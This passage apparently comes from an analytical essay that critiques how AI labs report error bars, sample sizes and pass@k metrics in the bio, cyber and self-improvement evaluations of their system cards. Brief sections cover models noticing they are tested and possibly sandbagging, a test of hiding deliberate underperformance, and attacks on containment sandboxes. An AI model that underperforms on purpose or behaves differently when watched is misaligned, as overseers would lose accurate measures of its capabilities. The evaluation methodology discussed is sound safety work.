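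For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a larger exercise. Passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Seven out of nine said the same for Mythos 5.1. The 95% interval is 54% to 96% for 13 out of 16 and 40% to 97% for seven out of nine, so the figures don't show a change. These intervals assume that the answers are independent, which they aren't if the participants again worked in teams.

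The second scenario is a bigger improvement than the extra people, because it gives some idea of how results vary between problems. Other figures in the same passages are given without a spread. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model belongs below CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have put it above. Anthropic hasn't set that threshold, which is a serious gap because readers need it to tell from an error bar whether a result is clearly above or below CB-2.

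### The capability index

To assess whether a model can automate AI research, Anthropic relies most on its staff's experience of working with the model, which has no sample size in the ordinary sense. It no longer runs its older automated research tasks, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. One internal test, CoBench, measures whether a model can diagnose technical problems that Anthropic's engineers solved in the past. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and takes Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it can't replace them. Anthropic doesn't say how many problems the test contains.

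The other main number is the Anthropic ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built. The index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Anthropic fixes the scale by setting Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130.

| Model | Index | 95% interval | n |
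|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

The n seems to be the number of benchmarks on which each model has a score. According to a caption, Anthropic computes the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Benchmarks are the right unit to resample for a claim about general ability.

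Unless Anthropic also rescaled the results, which it doesn't mention, the interval is only about half as wide as it should be. The calculation behind this is the author's own, not Anthropic's. Suppose the index were a plain average of n benchmark scores, each with variance σ². A fresh set of n benchmarks would give an average with variance σ²/n. If someone instead keeps the same benchmarks and repeatedly draws a fraction f of them without replacement, the averages vary around the full average with variance

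(σ²/n) × (1 − f)/f

With f = 0.8, the last factor is 0.25, so the variance is a quarter of what it should be and the standard error is half. The refits are too similar because any two share at least three-quarters of their benchmarks. Subsamples of 90% would make the interval a third of the right width, and subsamples of 50% would make it about right. The width therefore depends on the subsample fraction, which has nothing to do with the evidence. On the invented suite, 80% subsamples of the tasks would give about ±6 points instead of ±12.2.

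The usual correction is to multiply the spread by √(f/(1 − f)), which is 2 for 80% subsamples (f = 0.8). Doubling the distance from the estimate to each end of the Mythos 5.1 interval gives roughly 154 to 176. The interval is lopsided, so the exact answer depends on the method. Standard subsampling theory also swaps the two distances, which gives 148 to 170. The factor of two is approximate because the index isn't a plain average. With only 100 refits, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme ones.

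The interval for Mythos 5.1, which has 46 benchmarks, is only 18% wider than the one for Mythos 5, which has 97. It would be 45% wider if the number of benchmarks were all that mattered. Much of the uncertainty therefore seems to be common to all the models, perhaps because it concerns the scale itself, and it would largely cancel in a comparison between two of them. Anthropic doesn't provide an interval for the difference between two models, which would show how much cancels, so a reader can't tell whether the 1.25 points between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 reflect a real difference.

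Anthropic uses the index to argue that progress has not sped up again since a jump with Mythos Preview in April. The score for Mythos 5.1 is consistent with that, but with a properly scaled interval it would probably also be consistent with a moderate acceleration.

Newer values have come without intervals. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) repeats two figures from an Anthropic post, 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for an internal model. The Fable 5.2 figure is above even the doubled interval for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, so some of the 17-point difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.1 could be a shift in the scale, though in September Anthropic described such shifts as well within its error bars. Checking this would require values for both models from the same edition of the index. In a statement included in the Mythos 5.2 card,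 METR (2026) calls that model a substantial step up, based mainly on one AI research task and on information from Anthropic.

### Cyber tests

Anthropic gives more counts for its cyber tests than for anything else. For example, it made five attempts at each of the 41 V8 browser engine flaws in ExploitBench, the suite on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. It did this in each of two conditions, for 410 attempts in all. In the plain condition, the model works without interruption. In the other, the testing software tells it to keep going if it stops early without reaching full code execution.

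Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 attempts (54.1%) across 41 flaws in V8. If all the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is ±4.8 points. If the model either always or never succeeds at a given flaw, the interval for flaws of this kind is ±15.3 points. Anthropic doesn't report successes per flaw, so the effective sample size could be anything from 41 to 410. Because all the flaws are in V8, the result can support a claim about recent V8 flaws but not about software in general.

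Each flaw can contribute at most ten successes, so a total of 222 means that Mythos 5.1 exploited at least 23 different flaws. In a post about exploit tests, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws, with both conditions combined. Mythos 5.1 therefore exploited at least two more, though the two counts may not come from the same number of attempts. Without an exact count for Mythos 5.1, its result also can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's best-of-five score.

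Anthropic also reports partial credit. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 steps, and Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 in the plain condition and 12.61 in the other. The Decoder gives 9.55 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview. For another metric, the percentage of steps completed for each flaw, Anthropic used only three of the five attempts, chosen at random. This adds noise for no benefit, since averaging over all ten possible sets of three would give the same score in expectation.

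In a test called OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source code and build an exploit for it. The test has about 830 starting points from 228 projects. Mythos 5.1 got the top score 17 times, Mythos 5 got it 13 times and Opus 5 got it four times. Anthropic calls this "a step up" from both earlier models. If each model made one attempt per starting point, which the company doesn't confirm, the evidence for a step up from Mythos 5 is thin. Even if Mythos 5.1 got the top score on the same 13 starting points as Mythos 5 and on four more, which is the most favourable possibility, four differences in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The evidence for an improvement on Opus 5 is much stronger, because the difference would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, however the two models' successes overlap. Both calculations assume that results from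 starting points in the same project are unrelated.

ExploitGym is the largest of the cyber tests, with 869 known flaws: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. Anthropic charts the number of successful exploits under limits of two and six hours, but doesn't say how many attempts the models made at each flaw. It discloses that the model being tested judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. Each model in the comparison therefore has a different judge, and a larger sample wouldn't remove any bias this causes.

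### Fifty starting points and two bugs

The Firefox 147 test grew out of earlier work in which Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 managed to exploit them only twice in "several hundred attempts", which could be a rate of 1% or much less. The company then turned the exercise into a standard test. Mozilla fixed all of the flaws in Firefox 148.

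In the September card, Anthropic describes the test as five attempts at each of 50 categories of crashes, or 250 attempts in total. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits (98.0%), Mythos 5 produced 221 (88.4%) and Opus 5 produced 131 (52.4%).

A reader could have worked out the number of attempts from the older results. *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on the test, already describes 50 categories. The April card reports 72.4% for Mythos Preview, and the June card reports 88.4% and 8.8%. If every category got the same number of attempts, the total must be a multiple of 50. The smallest multiple that fits any of these percentages is 250, and it fits all three, with 181, 221 and 22 successes.

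The 250 attempts are much less evidence than they seem because "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs", according to the April card, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. With those bugs removed, Mythos Preview's success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

This can happen because the model can see the whole collection of crashes and may choose which flaw to develop, even though each attempt begins from one of the 50 categories. The test is therefore closer to 250 attempts at a single task, finding and exploiting the weakest point in one collection, than to a test of 50 separate problems. For claims about browser flaws in general, the April result has an effective sample size closer to two than to 50.

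In the second experiment, Anthropic seems to have removed the two bugs from the collection but still started from all 50 categories. Five attempts at each would make 250, and 11 successes would give the reported 4.4%. flyingpenguin takes the 4.4% to be the rate on the 48 remaining categories, but that would mean 240 attempts, and no number of successes out of 240 rounds to 4.4%.

flyingpenguin, a blog that is hostile to Anthropic, concludes that the 72.4% reflects two lucky finds and that without them Mythos Preview can't be distinguished from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is right that the score doesn't mean the model can exploit 72% of flaws. But "lucky" is unfair, since picking out the usable flaws was part of the test, and an attacker needs only one. Failing to separate two models when success is rare doesn't show that they are equally good, either.

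The September card has no result with the easiest bugs removed, so the 245 successes of Mythos 5.1 could come from two bugs or many more. The rise from 221 to 245 is too large to be chance variation between attempts, so Mythos 5.1 is better at this test. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card, but the Firefox test can measure little further progress because a newer model could gain at most five successes.

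### The five facts, test by test

In the September card, Anthropic doesn't report all five facts for any automated test. It usually gives the number of tasks, but it gives the number of attempts for only four of the 11 tests in the table below. It reports results for individual attempts only for the two tests developed with Dyno, and makes the resampling unit clear only for the capability index. The most important fact about the Firefox test appeared in the April card, which reported that nearly all of an earlier model's successes came from two bugs.

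Some errors would remain even with full disclosure, because they affect every attempt in the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an example from the Mythos 5.2 card. In an audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model thought it was being tested and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audit didn't measure dangerous capabilities, but if a model held back on capability tests for the same reason, its scores would be too low on every attempt and the error bars would look normal.

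| Test (Mythos 5.1 card) | Tasks | Attempts per task | Outcomes per task | Resampling unit | How tasks are related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology | 2 | Not stated | One score for each task | Not stated | Not stated |
| VCT | Not stated | Not stated | No | Bootstrap, unit unclear | Not stated |
| DNA screening | 10 pathogens | Not stated | Only the number of pathogens cleared | Bootstrap, unit unclear | Not stated |
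| RNA design | 1 | 8, in each of 2 conditions | Yes, as points, with low design scores left out | None; attempts plotted | Only one task |
| Viral shell prediction | 1 shell, 1,000 variants | 8, in each of 5 conditions | Yes, as points | None; attempts plotted | All variants of one shell |
| CoBench | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated | All from Anthropic's own work |
| Capability index | 46 benchmarks | Not stated | No | Benchmarks, in 80% subsamples | Not stated |
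| ExploitBench | 41 | 5, in each of 2 conditions | No, only totals and averages | Not stated | All in V8 |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 | Not stated | No | Not stated | 228 projects |
| ExploitGym | 869 | Not stated | No | Not stated | Three groups of targets |
| Firefox 147 | 50 categories | 5 | No, only totals | Not stated | One shared collection; reliance on two bugs reported only in April |

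## OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models released in April 2025, states what its error bars treat as random. (The company's website mistakenly dates the card March 2024.) Anthropic's September card lacks such a statement for most of its tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, no longer includes one in its account of the capability tests.

Both cards report tests under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds called High and Critical for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in all three areas. It judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

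### Pass@1 and pass@12

The o3 card uses different metrics for different kinds of task. For SWE-bench Verified, a suite of real software problems, OpenAI reports pass@1, calculated by averaging four attempts at each of 477 tasks. It chose this metric because the model, like a working engineer, has to write its fix without seeing the tests used to grade it.

For hacking tests, the main metric is pass@12, the share of challenges solved in at least one of 12 attempts. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and finding the string confirms success. That makes it reasonable to count the best of several attempts, although OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 12. o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones. There were "over 100" challenges, but the text doesn't give the number at each level.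 If 40 were professional, the 59% would have an interval of about ±15 points as an estimate for professional challenges in general.

OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". The usual estimator averages over every set of 12 attempts out of the 16. A challenge solved once then adds 0.75 to the total, one solved twice adds 0.95, and one solved four times adds almost exactly as much as one solved every time. The score therefore barely differs between a 25% success rate and a 100% one. If "best set" instead means the 12 most successful attempts, one success gets full credit and the metric is equivalent to pass@16. The phrase could also mean the best of several test set-ups.

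Pass@12 is more of a problem when the model never succeeds. OpenAI built two simulated networks for the models to attack, one modelled on a small online retailer and a simpler one. It ran 30 attempts per configuration on the first and 16 on the second. No model succeeded on either network without partial solution code, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for not considering the models a high risk for autonomous cyber operations.

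Thirty failures put a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate for one attempt. A model with that rate would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. For the simpler network, the bounds are 17% for one attempt and 89% for 12. A published pass@12 of zero is therefore very weak evidence about the true pass@12. These bounds are for one model in one configuration. Repeated failures across several versions of the models make such high values less likely, but the evidence comes from only two networks.

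The number of tasks can also be unclear. OpenAI says PaperBench, which asks models to replicate AI research, has 8,316 "individually gradable tasks". These are marking criteria for 20 papers, and a model that can't get a paper's code to run will fail many of that paper's criteria together. The effective sample size for a claim about replicating papers in general is much closer to 20 than to 8,316.

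### Consensus over 32 answers

OpenAI uses a third metric, cons@32, for a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. The metric appears in the GPT-6 card's appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI doesn't define it there, but the name normally means that the model answers each question 32 times and only its most common answer is scored.

OpenAI doesn't give a reason for using consensus, though there are reasonable ones. The 80% threshold for this test is also a consensus score, based on the most common expert answer to each question. And a user who doesn't know the right answer can still ask a model the same question many times and go with the majority, but can't pick out the single correct attempt that would be enough for pass@k.

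However, a consensus score doesn't show how often the model is right. Suppose the invented suite were multiple-choice, with four options per question. On the ten middling questions, the model is right 40% of the time. The right answer wins the vote about 85% of the time if the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, but only about 13% of the time if they all fall on one option. The consensus score for the suite would be about 41% in the first case and 23% in the second, although pass@1 is 30% in both.

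Voting also makes a score look more stable than the model is. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the vote gives the correct answer 87% of the time, so repeating the whole test would change few of the results. The 1,920 answers give only 60 outcomes, and the effective sample size for a claim about questions of this kind is at most 60.

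GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2%, just under the 80% threshold. With 60 questions, the interval is about ±10 points, so the test can't show which side of the threshold the model is on. The score is also impossible if each question is marked right or wrong, because 47 correct answers would be 78.3% and 48 would be 80.0%. GPT-6 Luna's 69.2% has the same problem. Both scores are possible with half points, as 47.5 and 41.5 out of 60. OpenAI may have given half credit for tied votes or averaged two runs.

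The treatment of refusals affects the result even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on this test (38 out of 60), well below the threshold. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also reports a score that counts its 16 refusals as successes. That score was 90.00% (54 out of 60), well above the threshold.

### Resampling attempts but not problems

In the o3 card, OpenAI computes 95% intervals for pass@1 with a bootstrap that "resamples model attempts per problem". It warns that the method "can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets" because it leaves out variation between problems. The card gives no method for computing intervals around the pass@12 scores.

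On the invented suite, the procedure would work like this:

1. Keep all 40 tasks. For each one, draw ten outcomes at random, with replacement, from its ten recorded attempts.
2. Calculate the score from the 400 drawn outcomes.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The model always solves eight of the 40 tasks and never solves 22, so only the ten it sometimes solves can change the score from one draw to the next. For each of these ten, the success rate over ten attempts has a variance of 0.24/10, or 0.024. The variance of the score is therefore 10 × 0.024/40², and the interval is ±2.4 points. This is the fixed-suite interval, and it suits OpenAI's stated purpose of reflecting "the inherent variation in evaluation results".

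The warning about very small datasets is too narrow, however. The task-population interval is wider than the attempts-only interval by a factor of

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ))

This formula doesn't include the number of tasks, because adding tasks narrows both intervals in the same proportion. The narrower interval would therefore understate the uncertainty by the same factor with 4,000 tasks as with 40. For the invented suite, that factor is 5.1. It grows with the number of attempts per task. With 100 attempts per task, the two intervals would be ±0.8 and ±12.0.

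On SWE-bench Verified, a version of o3 trained not to refuse scored 71%. OpenAI doesn't publish ρ for this suite, but Zhou, Wen and colleagues found a median of 0.744 on other programming problems. If ρ were the same here, four attempts at each of 477 tasks would give an interval of ±1.0 points by OpenAI's method and ±3.7 points for a claim about similar software problems. Even with 477 tasks, the published interval would be too narrow for that claim by a factor of about 3.6.

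OpenAI also warns that the intervals can be too narrow when a task's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail four out of four attempts about two-thirds of the time. The bootstrap can then draw only failures, as if success were impossible. Averaged over all tasks, this makes the interval too narrow even under the fixed-suite reading, by about 13% with four attempts per task and 5% with ten. With one attempt per task, the interval has zero width.

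### GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 card repeats the o3 card's remarks on elicitation almost word for word but omits the paragraph on confidence intervals. The text gives no interval for any of OpenAI's own capability scores, and it doesn't explain how any error bars in the charts were calculated.

OpenAI does give intervals for some other tests in the same card. On a fixed set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, the older GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 57.0% of the time, with an interval from 51.9% to 62.1%, which implies a sample size of about 360. The model's results on the four other prompt sets imply sample sizes of about 360 to 380, so the sets are probably similar in size. To test whether GPT-6 Astra can hide deliberate underperformance, OpenAI used 400 questions with three samples each and computed Wilson intervals, a standard method for independent pass-or-fail outcomes.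 If it applied the method to every sample, it treated answers to the same question as independent.

The table covers seven of the capability tests. Its last column is calculated from the published counts and applies to a claim about similar tasks. The calculation assumes that the tasks are unrelated to one another.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Metric and score | Outcomes per task | 95% interval |
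|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (biology) | 108 questions | Not stated; 3 fits | Pass@1, 41.36% | No | ±5.4 to ±9.3 points |
| Laboratory knowledge (biology) | 60 questions | 32, if scored by consensus | Consensus, 63.33% | No | ±12.2 points |
| Viral shell packaging (biology) | 1 dataset, 1,100 sequences | Not stated | Rank correlation, 0.528 | No | About ±0.05, for new sequences only |
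| Sandbox Bench (cyber) | 22 challenges | Not stated | Share solved, 45.5% | Counts for three categories | ±20.8 points |
| SRE-Bench (cyber) | 262 binaries from 19 programs | 4 | Pass@4, 99.2% | No | 97.3% to 99.9% |
| Research debugging (self-improvement) | 41 bugs | Not stated | Share solved, 78.05% | No | ±12.7 points |
| NanoGPT (self-improvement) | 1 | Not stated | Training time saved; no score in the text | No | None |

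#### A score that a reader can work back from

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI doesn't state the number of attempts per question, but it seems to have made three, judging by its scores, which have two decimal places. The score of 41.36% matches 134 successes out of 324, but no whole number of successes out of 108 or 216. The refusal-adjusted score of 45.37% also fits, as 147 out of 324. With three attempts per question, the effective sample size would be between 108 and 324. The same method suggests five attempts at each of the 322 questions in a virology test.

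OpenAI's threshold for ProtocolQA is 54%. If the effective sample size is 324, the upper end of the interval around the refusal-adjusted score is 50.8%, so the model is below the threshold. If it is 108, the upper end is 54.8%, so it is unclear whether the model is below the threshold. With the invented suite's ρ of 0.71, a bootstrap that resamples only attempts would give ±2.9 points, making the gap between the score and the threshold look much more certain than it is.

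The 54% threshold is also uncertain. It came from 19 scientists, and OpenAI describes it as their 80th percentile in the GPT-6 card but as their "consensus" in the o3 card. If it is the 80th percentile, and all 19 answered every question, a 95% interval for that percentile in the wider group of scientists would run from the eighth-highest score to the highest.

None of this affected how OpenAI treated the model, because OpenAI applies High biology safeguards as a precaution. It has done so since at least the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which treats GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

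The sampling error matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High. One of its tests uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The score of 78.05% matches 32 out of 41, though several attempts per bug could give the same percentage. The interval is at most ±12.7 points if the bugs are unrelated. OpenAI says the score is below its threshold for High, but the text doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't compare the gap between the two with the interval.

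#### Scores that resist the method

In NanoGPT, another self-improvement test, the model gets one graphics processor and tries to make a small language model train faster. The score is the fraction of training time saved, so the binomial variance formula, p(1 − p), doesn't apply. OpenAI published no interval, and the text gives neither GPT-6 Astra's score nor the number of trials. It reports only that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the best human solution scores 72.38%.

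The formula doesn't apply to the viral shell test either, but with 1,100 test sequences, the standard approximation for a rank correlation gives a margin of error of about ±0.05. GPT-6 Astra's score of 0.528 therefore falls below the 0.600 cutoff by more than chance variation between sequences would explain. This calculation leaves out variation between attempts, and it can't show how the model would do on a different virus.

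In SRE-Bench, the model must work out what a program does without its source code. The 262 binaries come from only 19 programs, compiled and protected in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@4 of 68.7% has an interval of ±5.6 points if the binaries are unrelated, and about ±21 points if all the versions of a program succeed or fail together. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% (260 of 262), which is a clear improvement in either case.

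Sandbox Bench is small, but OpenAI gives more detail about it. It tests whether a model can attack software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on four of five runtimes, five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one runtime and nothing else. If the two models were equally capable, a gap of ten successes to one would occur by chance about 1% of the time or less, whether or not Astra also succeeded on the runtime that Sol did. But with only 22 targets, Astra's score of 45.5% is a poor guide to how often it would succeed against other software of this kind.

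One null result probably has little to do with sampling error. In a protein test that OpenAI is retiring, the model is shown five candidate molecules, one of which binds to a target, but isn't told how many bind. GPT-6 Astra and a version of it trained not to refuse both scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. Across 43 proteins, a score of zero is too low to be bad luck if the model named one candidate each time. It may have named several or none, in which case the zero is weak evidence about whether it can recognise a binder.

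### GPT-6.2 Astra

Eleven weeks after the GPT-6 card, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, the first model it has released that does (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the tests that informed each capability decision and for "additional informational assessments". This helps readers because an uncertain score matters most when a decision depends on it.

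One of the new biology tests, Bio-Probe, has very few tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, in which the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 48% to 89%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Results from the same academic may also be related, which would widen the interval. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which is appropriate for a sample this small.

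## Google DeepMind's model cards and safety framework reports

Google DeepMind reports the results of its hacking tests as the number of challenges solved out of a total. A challenge counts as solved if at least one of the model's N attempts succeeds, so the metric is pass@k with k = N. The company has used different values of N for different models, so readers need to know N to interpret the count.

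Google DeepMind publishes results in short model cards and longer safety reports. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in spring 2025, "meager". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report once per model family, and that report followed in June. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, gives the most information about attempts. It compares the model with "critical capability levels", at which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and with lower alert thresholds that prompt a closer look.

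### What a solved challenge means

The main cyber suite has 50 capture-the-flag challenges, 12 of them hard. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard ones, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. An appendix gives the number of attempts:

| Model | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 on hard challenges, 32 to 46 on others |
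| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 |

This is more than Anthropic or OpenAI disclose for many of their tests, but most per-task outcomes are still unknown. Gemini 3 Pro failed one hard challenge in all 75 attempts and solved each of the other 11 between one and 75 times, so its pass@1 score on the hard challenges could be anywhere from 1.2% (11 successes in 900 attempts) to 91.7% (825 in 900). If Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the 12 with 100 attempts at each, its pass@1 was between 0.5% and 50%. Because these ranges overlap, the counts alone don't prove that the success rate per attempt went up.

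Counting a challenge as solved after a single success makes sense if attackers can keep trying, and it guards against underestimating a model. But Google DeepMind also says it uses these challenges to estimate how much the model would reduce the cost of an attack, and that estimate requires the success rate. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100. If each attempt costs the same, an attack using the second model is 50 times as expensive. Yet after 200 attempts, the first model would almost certainly have solved the challenge at least once, and the second would have an 87% chance of having done so.

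#### A count that rises while the model stays the same

In a hypothetical set of 12 challenges, a model has a 50% chance of solving each of three challenges in one attempt, a 5% chance for each of another three, 1% for three more and 0.1% for the last three. Its pass@1 is 14% however many attempts the tester makes, but the expected number of challenges solved at least once rises with more attempts.

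| Attempts per challenge | Expected number solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 9.1 |

Going from 10 attempts to 200 doubles the number of challenges solved. Whether a model reaches an alert threshold of, say, eight solved challenges would therefore depend partly on how many attempts the tester runs.

The effect depends on how many challenges have low success rates. The invented suite of 40 tasks has none with a success rate above 0% but below 40%, so its count would level off at 18 after about ten attempts. Google DeepMind says it raised N for newer models to get a better signal on "difficult, low-probability tasks", so it evidently expects its own suite to include such tasks.

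### From six to eleven

Whether the rise from six to 11 could be luck depends on the claim being made. If the claim is only about these 12 challenges, chance enters through the attempts. The report credits the six to "Gemini 2.5 models" in general. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved them and that it and Gemini 3 Pro had identical success rates. A gap this large would be most likely if those rates were about 0.7% on every challenge, and even then Gemini 3 Pro would come out five or more ahead only about 1% of the time. If the comparison is instead with Deep Think, which had only 50 attempts, the probability could be as high as one in eight.

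A claim about hard challenges of this kind also has to allow for which challenges were chosen. If Gemini 3 Pro solved the same six and five more, five differences in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16. If the one challenge it failed was among the earlier six, the split is six to one, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Google DeepMind discloses that Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 challenges it solved. Its experts thought the model could probably have solved both without the shortcuts, and counting both as solved is the cautious choice. If they are excluded, the count is nine and the evidence for a general improvement is weak.

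The test itself also changed, which is a larger problem. Gemini 3 Pro had a web search tool and other tools that earlier models lacked, and it could take more steps per attempt. The report says these differences rule out a strict comparison between models. It also lists "increased attempt budgets" among the new model's advantages, although the appendix shows that Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro or 2.5 Flash. The results improved, but a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

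Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports "an increase in cyber capabilities" over Gemini 3 Pro but gives no count, and it refers readers to the earlier model's report for more detail. In Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on each problem, the model did considerably worse once the testers accounted for the cost of that computation. Comparing results at equal cost would avoid the problem of unequal N, but the card gives no figures for the comparison.

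### Zero out of 13

Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber, so Google DeepMind needed other evidence that the model was below the critical level. The company had built a second, harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating a whole attack from reconnaissance onwards, and the model solved none of them from beginning to end. Google DeepMind calls these results preliminary but also says they "confirm" that the model is below the critical level.

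If the model also made 75 attempts at each of these 13 challenges, it failed 975 times. That is strong evidence that its average success rate on them is below about 0.3%, but much weaker evidence about similar challenges. By the usual 95% bound, up to 21% of similar challenges could be solvable within 75 attempts. The 13 challenges cover seven types of attack, and the bound rises to 35% if the model can solve either all or none of the challenges of each type.

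The null result is even less reassuring if attackers can make many attempts. A model with a 0.3% success rate on every challenge would fail all 975 attempts about 5% of the time, but someone who used it for 1,000 attempts at one challenge would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The all-or-nothing scoring also hides partial progress. A model that completed every stage except one could be very useful to an attacker who can do the remaining stage unaided, and Google DeepMind doesn't report how far Gemini 3 Pro got.

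### Biology question sets

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report put labelled confidence intervals around its score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also uses. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded this report and the OpenAI and Anthropic reports from that spring against a reporting standard called STREAM. They found no such intervals for this test in the other two. The label alone doesn't show whether the questions or the answers were treated as random.

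The Gemini report omitted human scores, so Reed and colleagues added them. They judged that the model beat experts on three of six question sets and was "plausibly within the margin of error" on the other three. If the intervals reflected only variation between answers, the margin for a claim about virology questions in general would be wider, and some of the three wins might also fall within it. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, which is a further problem for that comparison.

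Google DeepMind explains the procedure more fully for Gemini 3 Pro. It asked each question several times, shuffling the answer options so that a preference for one position wouldn't affect the score, and reported the overall proportion of correct answers. The number of repeats varied between models and question sets. Google DeepMind describes the improvement on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions, as statistically significant and the change on the virology test as not significant, but doesn't name the statistical test or the resampling unit.

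If the calculation treated all the answers as independent, the error bars would be too narrow for claims about new questions, and a result called "significant" could easily not be. Comparing two models on the same questions would cancel some of that error, but only if the calculation pairs their results question by question.

Besides these scores, the biology decision drew on open-ended questions and expert red-teaming. The published conclusions are mostly qualitative. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode gave "highly accurate and actionable" information. The card has no number that would let a reader compare this apparently substantial change with noise.

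### Machine-learning research

To test whether a model could automate AI research, Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a suite of seven research engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. It leaves out the two that need internet access. The model gets 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five, and on most of them only its best attempt counts. On one task, the company uses the average score because the model can't see its own scores and so couldn't pick out its best attempt.

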